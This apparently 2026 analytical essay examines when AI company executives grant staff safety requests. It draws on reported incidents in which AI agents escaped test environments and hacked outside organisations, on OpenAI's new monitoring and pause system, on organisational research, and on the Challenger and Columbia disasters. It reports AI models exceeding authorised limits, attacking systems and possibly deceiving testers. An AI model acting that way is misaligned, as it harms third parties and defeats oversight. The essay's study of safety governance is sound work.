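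OpenAI reacted more strongly in September than the size of the incident might suggest. In July its models had attacked several outside companies. In September one model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. Its leaders had apparently become quicker to stop. They had just told the public that they would slow down when necessary, and carrying on after another escape would have been embarrassing. OpenAI has also reviewed its agents' activity more broadly since July and notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, so executives knew that Hugging Face wasn't an isolated case.

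The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of staff influence. On 28 September OpenAI halted the model's rollout because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The model had done badly in internal tests of whether it would stay within its authorised limits. A test result doesn't stop a release unless someone argues that it matters and an executive agrees, and both seem to have happened here before the public could use the model.

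It is unclear whether the researchers asked for a delay or only reported the results, and whether any executive resisted. If leadership would have stopped the release on seeing the results, the researchers did their job well but didn't have to persuade anyone. The July incident also made their case much easier, because an executive who had just spent weeks explaining one set of disobedient agents would need a very good reason to release another.

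The delay was also fairly short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after withholding GPT-6.1, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). In the meantime it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it had postponed GPT-6.1 to have more time to meet its safety criteria. It is unclear whether it fixed that model and renamed it or trained a different one.

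### Monitoring before and after July

Monitoring is where OpenAI's practice changed most visibly. It is also the area the two employees had written about. The company's August posts describe the position on either side of the incident:

| Activity | Before July 2026 | Requirement from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Monitors covered many frontier runs | Monitors must cover every run with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
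| Testing | No monitors on the tests that led to the attack | Monitors must cover every test with tools, for the same models |
| Internal use | Monitors covered a significant majority of coding agents | For Astra, monitors must cover every use with tools |

The new system starts with simple detectors that check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its written reasoning. For the most serious alerts, the system pages safety, security and research staff. If they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity. This lets on-call staff pause a run without first asking an executive, but only a run that has triggered an alert.

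By November, OpenAI said it was monitoring the training of all its frontier models. It also required an approved safety case, an argument that the work is safe enough, for any task in which a model acts as an agent (The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*). The company says a monitor caught the September incident. In July, about eight days passed between the first intrusion into Hugging Face's servers and the alert that exposed it.

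This evidence has serious limits, since nearly all of it comes from OpenAI and it compares what the company did before with what it required afterwards. "Many" runs might mean 40% or 90%, so outsiders can't tell how large the increase was. A requirement can also have exceptions or gaps that staff discover only when something goes wrong.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate probably overstates somewhat how well the monitors would work, because OpenAI tuned them during its review of the agents' records to recognise the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred. Monitors tuned this way may do worse on a new kind of attack.

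### Anthropic's changing position, and Meta's delay

Anthropic initially said it had no need to follow OpenAI, arguing on 14 August that it wouldn't have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But on 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, the company had announced that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. Staff had accidentally given the models internet access during tests.

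On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments. This doesn't strictly contradict its earlier statement, since a company can suspend particular tests and training tasks while still developing the model. The break-ins are the most likely cause, because the measures fit them closely.

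On 5 August, Meta acknowledged a similar accident, in which a mistake in setting up a cybersecurity test allowed its Muse model to reach the internet and hack another company. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September. He mentioned the delay while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, so he had an interest in presenting it as proof that companies can manage by themselves. It isn't clear whether the accident, a test result or Meta's staff prompted the delay.

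Anthropic went further in November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the decision, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

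The company also used the pause to move staff to safety work. Dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable had already switched to security, monitoring and other safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were moving, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). This could matter more than the six-week pause itself, because those employees can keep working on safety after training starts. The change could also be temporary, since leadership can reassign them again.

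Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, six weeks is almost half its lead. Anthropic lost less ground than that because it continued smaller-scale research. But a week of delay now holds back more progress than it used to. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

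Outsiders cannot check the dates because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining begins. But in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic said it had put off pretraining for "more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so even this sceptical author believes that Anthropic moved something in its schedule.

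The prospectus also makes it harder to separate commercial motives from concern about safety. A company about to sell shares has a financial reason to stop thieves from copying its most valuable property, whether or not it worries about catastrophe, but investors would have less reason to notice if Anthropic spent six weeks less on alignment. Amodei mentions both security and alignment in his essay, but doesn't say how the six weeks divide between them.

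Anthropic also kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But it postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and stopped releasing some newer models to the general public, which probably cost it revenue. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close, so the rise doesn't show that investors like safety delays.

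Staff concern plausibly influenced the November decision, but its effect is hard to establish. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September, and Hubinger had publicly agreed with his warning. On 24 November, Exame relayed an Axios report based on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. Employees described unreleased models that were harder to control, and people at the companies were debating whether to keep future models inside the laboratory or stop training more advanced ones. But Anthropic had decided on its delay by late October, so the debate may have come from the same worries without causing the decision.

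### Asking the government to slow everyone down

Staff can also ask for something their own executives cannot grant. In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, staff asked the US government to act on the pace of AI development. According to Axios, the frontier companies had also signed it by mid-August.

A company gives up much less by supporting such a letter than by stopping its own training. If its safety team asks it to pause for three months and it agrees, it loses three months to its rivals. If the team instead asks it to endorse a pause that the government would impose on everyone, it loses nothing unless the government acts, and even then its rivals have to stop too. A company that supports the letter therefore hasn't granted a safety request in the same sense as one that delays a training run.

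The letter may still have been a sensible choice. A rule for the whole industry would address executives' fear of losing ground to a less careful rival. If the company endorses such a rule but later resists it in practice, as could well happen, staff can quote the endorsement back to leadership. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained in September that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits, Axios reported.

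Amodei made a similar appeal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. He wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and this could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He also feared that a group of agents as disobedient as those in July, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

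He proposed three steps, none of which meant halting development. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

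Amodei, the chief executive of a leading AI company, thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believed an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Many safety researchers had already asked for the same thing.

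Other executives mostly agreed, at least in public. Sam Altman wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*), and he promised to admit outside evaluators as well. His remark is a sign that worries about speed were reaching OpenAI's leadership, though he didn't say who had raised them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Elon Musk endorsed the call but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding them would do little about the danger Amodei described, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were driven mainly by a model OpenAI had never meant to release.

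The US government was much less receptive. A few days before the essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the country couldn't pause because China wouldn't. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump also rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese leadership dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The steps that depended on governments were therefore unlikely to burden any company much in the near future.

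Critics also doubted Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A leading company benefits from a slowdown that applies to everyone, because it can keep its lead, but it gains much less from slowing down alone. Anthropic's six-week delay is therefore better evidence of sincerity than Amodei's essay.

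The same difference appears in a rule that Anthropic adopted in November. The company now waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company, which is more than four times as long. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says that Anthropic may lengthen the period.

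## What research on organisations says about speaking up

Most of the cases so far concern a few people at one company, OpenAI. Researchers who study organisations have interviewed and surveyed workers at many companies, so they can tell whether the same obstacles are common elsewhere. Little of their work covers frontier AI companies. Most of it concerns staff responsible for fairness or privacy in ordinary software, or people in restaurants, offices and the space programme, who were often asking for much less than a pause in training.

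### Ethics staff and the product teams they depend on

Ethics staff at technology companies often struggle to change products. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at large technology or consulting firms. Product teams were usually happy to help in principle, but the ethics staff had no authority to require changes before launch. They therefore had to win support one team at a time, and their success depended heavily on personalities.

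Product managers controlled the schedule and the money, and they resisted advice that would delay a launch. Companies also judged teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, which put ethics staff at a disadvantage because the harm they hoped to prevent was hard to count. An intern at a company that depended on users' attention had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose more money than restricting it. He never saw such evidence, so the company carried on as before. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising. Ethics staff can lose the relationships they rely on each time this happens.

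Some approaches worked better. Staff had good experiences when they reviewed a product at the design stage, before anyone had much to lose by changing it. One employee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Another found out who had the most influence on a team and made sure that person attended when he presented his results.

Ali and colleagues use the term "decoupling" for the gap between a company's policies and what those policies achieve. A company may publish a policy and ignore it, or carry it out without achieving its purpose. OpenAI's week of tests on GPT-4o could be an example of the second, since staff completed the tests but leadership had already set the launch date.

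People who speak up take on the personal risk themselves. One interviewee had started his company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch, with nothing to protect him if they objected. He thought companies often put this pressure on people too junior to make such decisions.

Companies are more receptive to staff concerns when they fear how outsiders will react. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. The interviewees' employers most often acted after bad publicity or under pressure from regulators, so staff learned to ask in meetings what would happen if the investigative news outlet ProPublica found out about a problem. Several companies created a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in models the companies were about to deploy.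 OpenAI followed the same pattern when it expanded monitoring after the Hugging Face attack, though that problem did far more harm.

Eleven of the 26 people did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Several said that colleagues listened to their concerns because of their own seniority. This makes it more believable that the Superalignment team's compute depended on Sutskever's standing, and suggests that many other teams also depend on a senior person's standing.

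Neither study can establish how often such staff fail, partly because both recruited some participants through personal referrals. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. The samples may therefore leave out the most frightened employees or overrepresent the most disappointed. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made at least one recommendation that nobody implemented. That 80% would include an auditor whose clients adopted 19 out of 20 recommendations, so the figure doesn't show how often clients ignore auditors' advice.

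### Small fixes and large objections

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) collected 115 survey responses from software engineers who had had ethical concerns about their work, and interviewed 21 of them. The concerns ranged from a bug that needed fixing to whether the engineer's whole industry should exist. The more of the business a concern called into question, the harder it was to resolve. The table pairs cases from the interviews with safety requests of a similar scope.

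| What the engineer questioned | What happened | Comparable safety request |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in a safety simulation for cranes | The company investigated and found a data-entry error | Correct a faulty test |
| A feature that tracked employees' locations | The manager agreed about privacy but rejected a technical limit as too much work | Add a safeguard |
| A telecoms product that might help the government spy on people | The engineer felt powerless because the product was already in use | Withdraw a model |
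| A business built on payday loans | The engineer saw no point in raising the concern | Pivot to safety |

The cases at the bottom of the table are only loosely comparable to AI companies. A payday lender has never claimed to exist for the good of its borrowers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both say they exist to make advanced AI go well. Staff who ask for a pivot at these AI companies can argue that they are defending the company's purpose, though they would still be asking it to give up much of its income.

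Some engineers got further by using an argument their managers already accepted. One researcher was worried about software that identifies people from their faces. He persuaded his company to build a tool that only checks whether two pictures show the same person, by arguing that the team was too small for the harder project of identifying people. The managers learned nothing about surveillance from this argument, and it would no longer have applied if they had hired more people.

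Others threatened to leave. An engineer working on hospital software refused to put patients at risk by rushing an update and told his manager to discipline or fire him, and management reconsidered. Another engineer objected to a rule that could wrongly deny people flood insurance, and quit when a manager threatened dismissal. When people resigned, employers often replaced them and continued the project, although losing a crucial developer could end it.

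Engineers found it easier to risk speaking up if they had savings and no dependants. Those whose visas depended on their employer had much less freedom to do so. A pleasant workplace didn't always help, since some respondents found it harder to challenge a friendly boss.

These engineers volunteered for a study about ethical concerns, so they can't represent the profession, but a larger survey suggests that regret, at least, is common. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that over half of 421 developers surveyed in 2024 had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Most also admitted they would ignore an ethical problem at work. Some may underestimate what they could do about such a problem. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, concluded that developers had some authority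 to intervene for ethical reasons but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they made.

### The bargaining power of scarce researchers

AI researchers can be bolder than most engineers, at least while they are hard to replace. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, analysed their campaigns since 2013 using a theory of bargaining in which each side's power depends on how much harm it can do to the other and how much it can withstand. An AI company can't run for long without its skilled staff, and in 2018 specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. A small British survey found that 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

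Belfield's best-known example is Project Maven, a contract between Google and the US Department of Defense. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April 2018, and in June Google announced it would not renew the contract. The letter probably mattered, but the contract had also become public by then, so Google faced outside pressure too.

Belfield thought researchers' power might not last. Universities were training more of them, and he couldn't tell whether demand would grow faster than supply. Few belonged to unions, and confidentiality agreements kept many from speaking publicly. The risk from automation has become more serious since he wrote. If AI models take over much of the research, a company can continue without a team that quits, so the team will have less leverage when it threatens to leave.

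Researchers can still act together. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed the July 2026 letter to the government about the pace of AI development, according to Fortune (2026). But a letter like this puts much less pressure on an employer than a threat to resign, such as the one OpenAI's staff made in 2023.

### Trust in internal channels at frontier companies

It is well documented that staff at frontier AI companies worry about safety. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a government-commissioned report that found significant concern among workers at leading AI companies. It is much less clear how many of them raise their concerns with management, or what they expect to happen if they do.

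The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who raise concerns, has interviewed current and former staff. In *Call on AI Companies*, it reports that many don't know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One person felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected that using them would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI did form a reasonably good impression of the system at one or more companies. It doesn't give the number of interviews, and people who talk to a whistleblowing group may trust their employers less than other staff do.

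AIWI and Coventry University have since designed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what might need reporting, what stops people from speaking up and how their company evaluates concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report that won't rank the companies, and respondents don't have to name their employer. The results could therefore show common reasons for staying silent, but not which company has the best channels for raising concerns.

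AIWI has also reviewed more than 70 cases of whistleblowing and published 22 of them. It found that all six named whistleblowers had tried internal channels before going outside the company, and that each company changed something afterwards. The first finding contradicts the idea that whistleblowers rush to the press. But it can't show that internal channels usually fail, because someone whose manager solves the problem has no reason to become a whistleblower.

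Staff have some formal protection when they speak up. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies said their policies protect people who report in good faith, even if they aren't certain that a violation occurred. OpenAI has run a 24-hour line for anonymous concerns since April 2024. Its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some issues may go to the board's audit committee.

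An employee might reasonably hesitate to use that line. In one of AIWI's anonymous cases, OpenAI's security team reportedly used a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages to work out who could have leaked information to the press. Looking for a leaker is different from tracing an internal complaint, but the difference may not reassure someone wondering whether their anonymity will last.

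*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives OpenAI's framework 25% for speak-up culture, because the policy it cites for raising concerns does not guarantee anonymity or protection from retaliation. The grade is based on a document's wording, so it may not reflect whether staff are afraid to speak up or whether managers listen.

Financial incentives can also discourage staff from speaking up. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that staff may censor themselves when everyone gains from a release or a rise in the company's value. An employee who delays a launch may cost colleagues money. The paper recommends anonymous surveys, private interviews and bonuses for compliance. The bonuses would at least give staff a financial reason to report a problem.

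### Fear, futility and the manager's reaction

Psychologists and management researchers have studied speaking up in other workplaces for decades. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Amy Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake, without suffering for it. Teams with more of it were more likely to ask for help, discuss errors and seek feedback.

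Later research supports the link. *Psychological Safety* (Frazier and colleagues, 2017) combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people. It found a correlation of about 0.5 between psychological safety and sharing information, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is large for this kind of research, but it may be somewhat inflated because the same people often rated both their team's safety and their own behaviour.

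Managers influence whether staff feel safe speaking up. In *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (2007), Detert and Burris surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain. Employees spoke up more when they thought their manager was open to ideas, even after the researchers allowed for differences in personality and job satisfaction. Managers' behaviour had the most effect on whether the best performers spoke up. If this holds at AI companies, a dismissive executive may discourage the researchers with the most valuable advice from giving it.

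Making it safe to speak up isn't enough, because people also stay quiet when they expect nothing to change. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, and 34 had at some point felt unable to raise an important issue with a superior. A quarter gave futility as a reason, about as many as feared punishment. A hotline and a rule against retaliation may help employees who fear punishment, but they do nothing for someone who has watched three colleagues make the same request without success.

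Managers also react differently to different kinds of advice. Ethan Burris's *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012) compared supportive suggestions, which help a plan work better, with challenging ones, which question the plan. In a field study and two experiments, managers rated people who made challenging suggestions as worse performers and were less likely to endorse their ideas. They also saw these people as less loyal and more threatening.

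A request for a faster test is supportive in this sense, since it helps a company release its model on schedule. A request to stop the release is a challenge, however politely the researcher puts it. Managers may therefore grant a researcher several small requests but refuse the most important one. Burris's results may not apply to AI executives, since the people in his studies weren't warning of catastrophe. A manager may care less about loyalty when the danger is that serious, or may feel more threatened because so much money is at stake.

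Some safety staff at frontier companies clearly aren't afraid to speak, as Hubinger and Marks showed when they publicly backed Coxon's warning.

### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints, letting hot gas escape. No shuttle had launched with its joints below 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was far colder.

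NASA managers attacked the recommendation. One said it appalled him, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers then left the call to talk privately. A senior executive told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund gave way, although his engineers still objected, and Thiokol told NASA to go ahead with the launch. A joint failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

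Lund later told the presidential commission on the accident that Thiokol normally had to prove a launch was safe, but that night he felt it had to prove the launch was unsafe. When the evidence is uncertain, this change can decide whether the rocket launches. Suppose engineers put the chance of disaster at 30%. If the rule is to launch only when they are at least 95% sure of safety, the rocket stays on the ground. If the rule is to delay only when they are at least 95% sure of disaster, the same estimate means it launches.

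The engineers also had only a few hours to prepare, and they presented their evidence badly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the most worried, could not quantify the danger and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness" in the data. Gas had leaked past a ring on a launch at 75°F too, so managers could argue that temperature wasn't the cause.

The engineers' charts had concentrated on flights with damaged rings. It would have helped to include the undamaged flights, which were essential to the pattern the commission later found. All four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is 35 in 10,626, or about 0.3%. The commission chose its dividing line after the accident, but the pattern was still a strong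 reason to wait.

AI companies can put the burden of proof on the staff who test for safety problems or on the staff who want to proceed. Under OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o, the testers had to find a reason to change which model the company launched. Under the company's later rule on safety cases for agents, the staff who want to proceed have to argue that it is safe to do so, if reviewers apply the rule strictly.

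### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), traced the 1986 space shuttle accident to decisions made years earlier. NASA had designed the booster joints to seal without any damage to their rubber O-rings. In 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas eroded one of the rings. Engineers studied the damage and decided that the ring had enough safety margin, and the flights continued. When damage appeared again, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

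Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People accept a departure from what they expected, nothing terrible happens, and they come to see it as normal, so the next departure looks small. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. In her account, NASA's managers mostly followed the rules, recording the damage and reviewing it before each launch.

Vaughan's explanation contradicts the popular view that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. It also calls for a different remedy, since punishing rule-breakers achieves little if everyone followed the rules. But it fits some people better than others. Boisjoly, at least, had not come to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 he warned his managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if the company didn't fix the joint.

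Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, where the time for safety tests fell from six months for GPT-4 to days for o3. If a company tests a model for a week and no disaster follows, a week starts to seem like enough, although the company may have been lucky or the model too weak to do much harm. Better tools can also justify shorter tests, so before leadership sets a launch date, staff could write down how much testing the model needs. They could then compare the testing it gets with that figure rather than with the testing for the previous release.

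### The refused images of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers studying the impact wanted the Department of Defense to photograph the wing in orbit. In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for images, all of which failed. On 1 February, Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth, and its crew of seven died.

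Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, had asked who needed the pictures and whether they had a formal requirement for them. The engineers could have justified a requirement by proving that the damage was serious, but they needed the pictures to prove it. They had also sent a request through an engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, and managers took this as a sign that the request wasn't critical.

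Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but didn't send it because he didn't want to bypass his superiors.

By then, managers were used to foam loss and thought of it as something to repair between flights. The investigators found that shuttles had shed foam on 65 of the 79 missions for which they had images. Managers also doubted that anyone could help the crew if the damage was serious. The investigators, however, concluded that another shuttle might have rescued the crew if NASA had recognised the danger early enough, though the attempt would have been very risky.

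NASA's safety staff attended the shuttle programme's meetings but mostly kept quiet. They relied on the programme for their funding, and the board that investigated the Columbia accident recommended a separate technical authority with its own money. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) argue in *How to design an AI ethics board* that an AI company's ethics board could reduce risk more easily if it had a direct line to the board of directors, ideally to a risk committee. Internal auditors could also help directors who would otherwise depend on management for information.

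Safety staff at AI companies face the engineers' dilemma whenever they ask for the means to look for a problem. GPT-4's testers took two months to find some of its concerning abilities. If they had needed to prove the danger after one week in order to continue, they would have failed. Executives can't grant every request to look further, because someone can always propose another test. But they can ask how much a test would cost and what its result might change, and staff can answer both questions before running it.

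### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

NASA's joints were supposed to seal without damage, so anyone could see that an eroded ring didn't meet the design. AI companies often lack such a clear standard. In Ali and colleagues' interviews, engineers who received a tool for measuring fairness asked whether they needed to reach 80% or 85%, and ethics staff often had no answer. Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2023 that AI risk management had no established best practices and seemed less advanced than in fields such as aviation.

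AI companies' safety frameworks now include some thresholds, but each company writes its own framework and can change it. So a researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous may not be able to name a standard it fails. Robinson sensibly advises learning from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, but AI companies can't simply copy those fields' safety limits, because engineers there have far more experience of how their machines fail.

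Tests of AI systems are also less reliable. Schuett and colleagues warn that AI systems might learn to deceive their operators and only pretend to be safe during testing. Good test results before a release would then be weaker evidence of safety than they are for a rubber ring, which gets stiff in the cold whether or not anyone is watching.

Some differences favour AI staff. Thiokol relied on NASA for an important contract, and its engineers couldn't easily move to another builder of shuttle boosters, whereas an AI researcher can often move to a rival within weeks. AI companies can also pause a training run or limit what a model is allowed to do, while a shuttle launch can't be reversed after lift-off. But unlike AI companies, NASA could wait for warmer weather without worrying that a competitor would launch in the meantime.

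### Six factors a company could test

These studies suggest several reasons why one request succeeds and another fails. A company could test them against its own records:

| Factor | Prediction | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Access to decision-makers | Requests do better when the person who found the problem presents it to the person who decides | Who attended, and how many managers stood between them |
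| An independent reporting line | Requests do better when the team they would delay has no control over the safety team's budget or pay | Who sets both |
| Measurable evidence | Requests do better when a result crosses a threshold that the company set in advance | The threshold, its date and the result |
| Allies in product teams | Requests do better when someone from the affected product supports them | Supporters on the day of the request |
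| Cost of the request | Requests do worse as the delay, compute or lost revenue grows | Days, chips and expected revenue |
| Timing | Requests do better before leadership has set a launch date | The dates of the request and of the decision to launch |

Nobody has tested these factors together at a frontier company, and a simple count of granted requests could make allies seem to matter when they don't. Suppose a company grants 80% of the requests that are easy to carry out and 30% of those that are hard, whether or not a product team supports them. Product teams are more willing to back easy requests, so 80 of the 100 requests they support are easy, compared with 20 of the 100 they don't. The company would then grant 70 of the supported requests and only 40 of the others, even though the support had no effect.

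The company would therefore need to compare requests of similar cost made at a similar stage. It would also need to check later whether staff received what leadership had granted, and survey them about requests they decided not to make. For a stronger test, it could choose at random which low-risk products get an early safety review and see whether staff obtain more changes to those products. It would be unethical to randomise access to the chief executive when a test has found something dangerous.

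## Why an executive who takes the risk seriously may still refuse

An executive can agree that a model is dangerous and still turn down a request to delay it. If Marks is right that Anthropic's most senior people worry the most, ignorance of the danger can't explain every refusal there. Other explanations depend on what the company would lose by delaying, what rivals will do, and how much the extra time would improve safety.

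### What a four-week delay is worth

Suppose testers ask for four more weeks before a launch. The delay would cost the company $4 billion, and the accident they fear would do $100 billion of harm. If the extra work cuts the chance of that accident from 2% to 1%, it prevents $1 billion of harm on average, and the executive refuses. If it cuts the chance from 10% to 5%, it prevents $5 billion, and she agrees. But if a rival would cause the same harm anyway half the time, the benefit falls to $2.5 billion, and she refuses.

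In general, the delay is worth its cost if:

(p₀ − p₁) × H × (1 − r) > C

Here p₀ is the chance of the harm without the delay, p₁ is the chance with it, H is the size of the harm, r is the chance that a rival would cause the harm anyway, and C is the cost of the delay. In the example, the testers have to cut the risk by more than 4 percentage points, or by more than 8 if r is a half.

The testers and the executive may disagree about any of these numbers. More tests could narrow a disagreement about the risk, and a sales forecast could narrow one about the cost. A disagreement about rivals is much harder to settle, because r depends on what another company will do months from now. It can also make the other numbers irrelevant, because an executive who sets r at 1 will refuse every delay, however bad the test results are.

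The calculation so far counts harm to everyone, but the company would pay for only part of it. If lawsuits and lost customers would cost it $10 billion of the $100 billion, halving a 10% risk saves the company an expected $0.5 billion, less than the $4 billion it would lose by delaying. An executive who counts only the company's money will refuse even if the company has no rivals. The delay is probably a better bargain for society than it first looked, because customers would spend some of that $4 billion with a competitor instead.

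Anthropic's prospectus reflects this division. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus is for investors, so this is weak evidence of what Anthropic's executives care about, but it does show which harms the company has to account for. These include harm to Anthropic from some of its rivals' accidents. Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

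Delaying a model can also delay its benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Someone who believes this would expect people to die because of a delay. But if a competitor would soon release an equally dangerous model, as assumed above, that model would probably be just as useful, so patients would lose less from one company's delay.

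### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could lead teams to take risks that all of them understand. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

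A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

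se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

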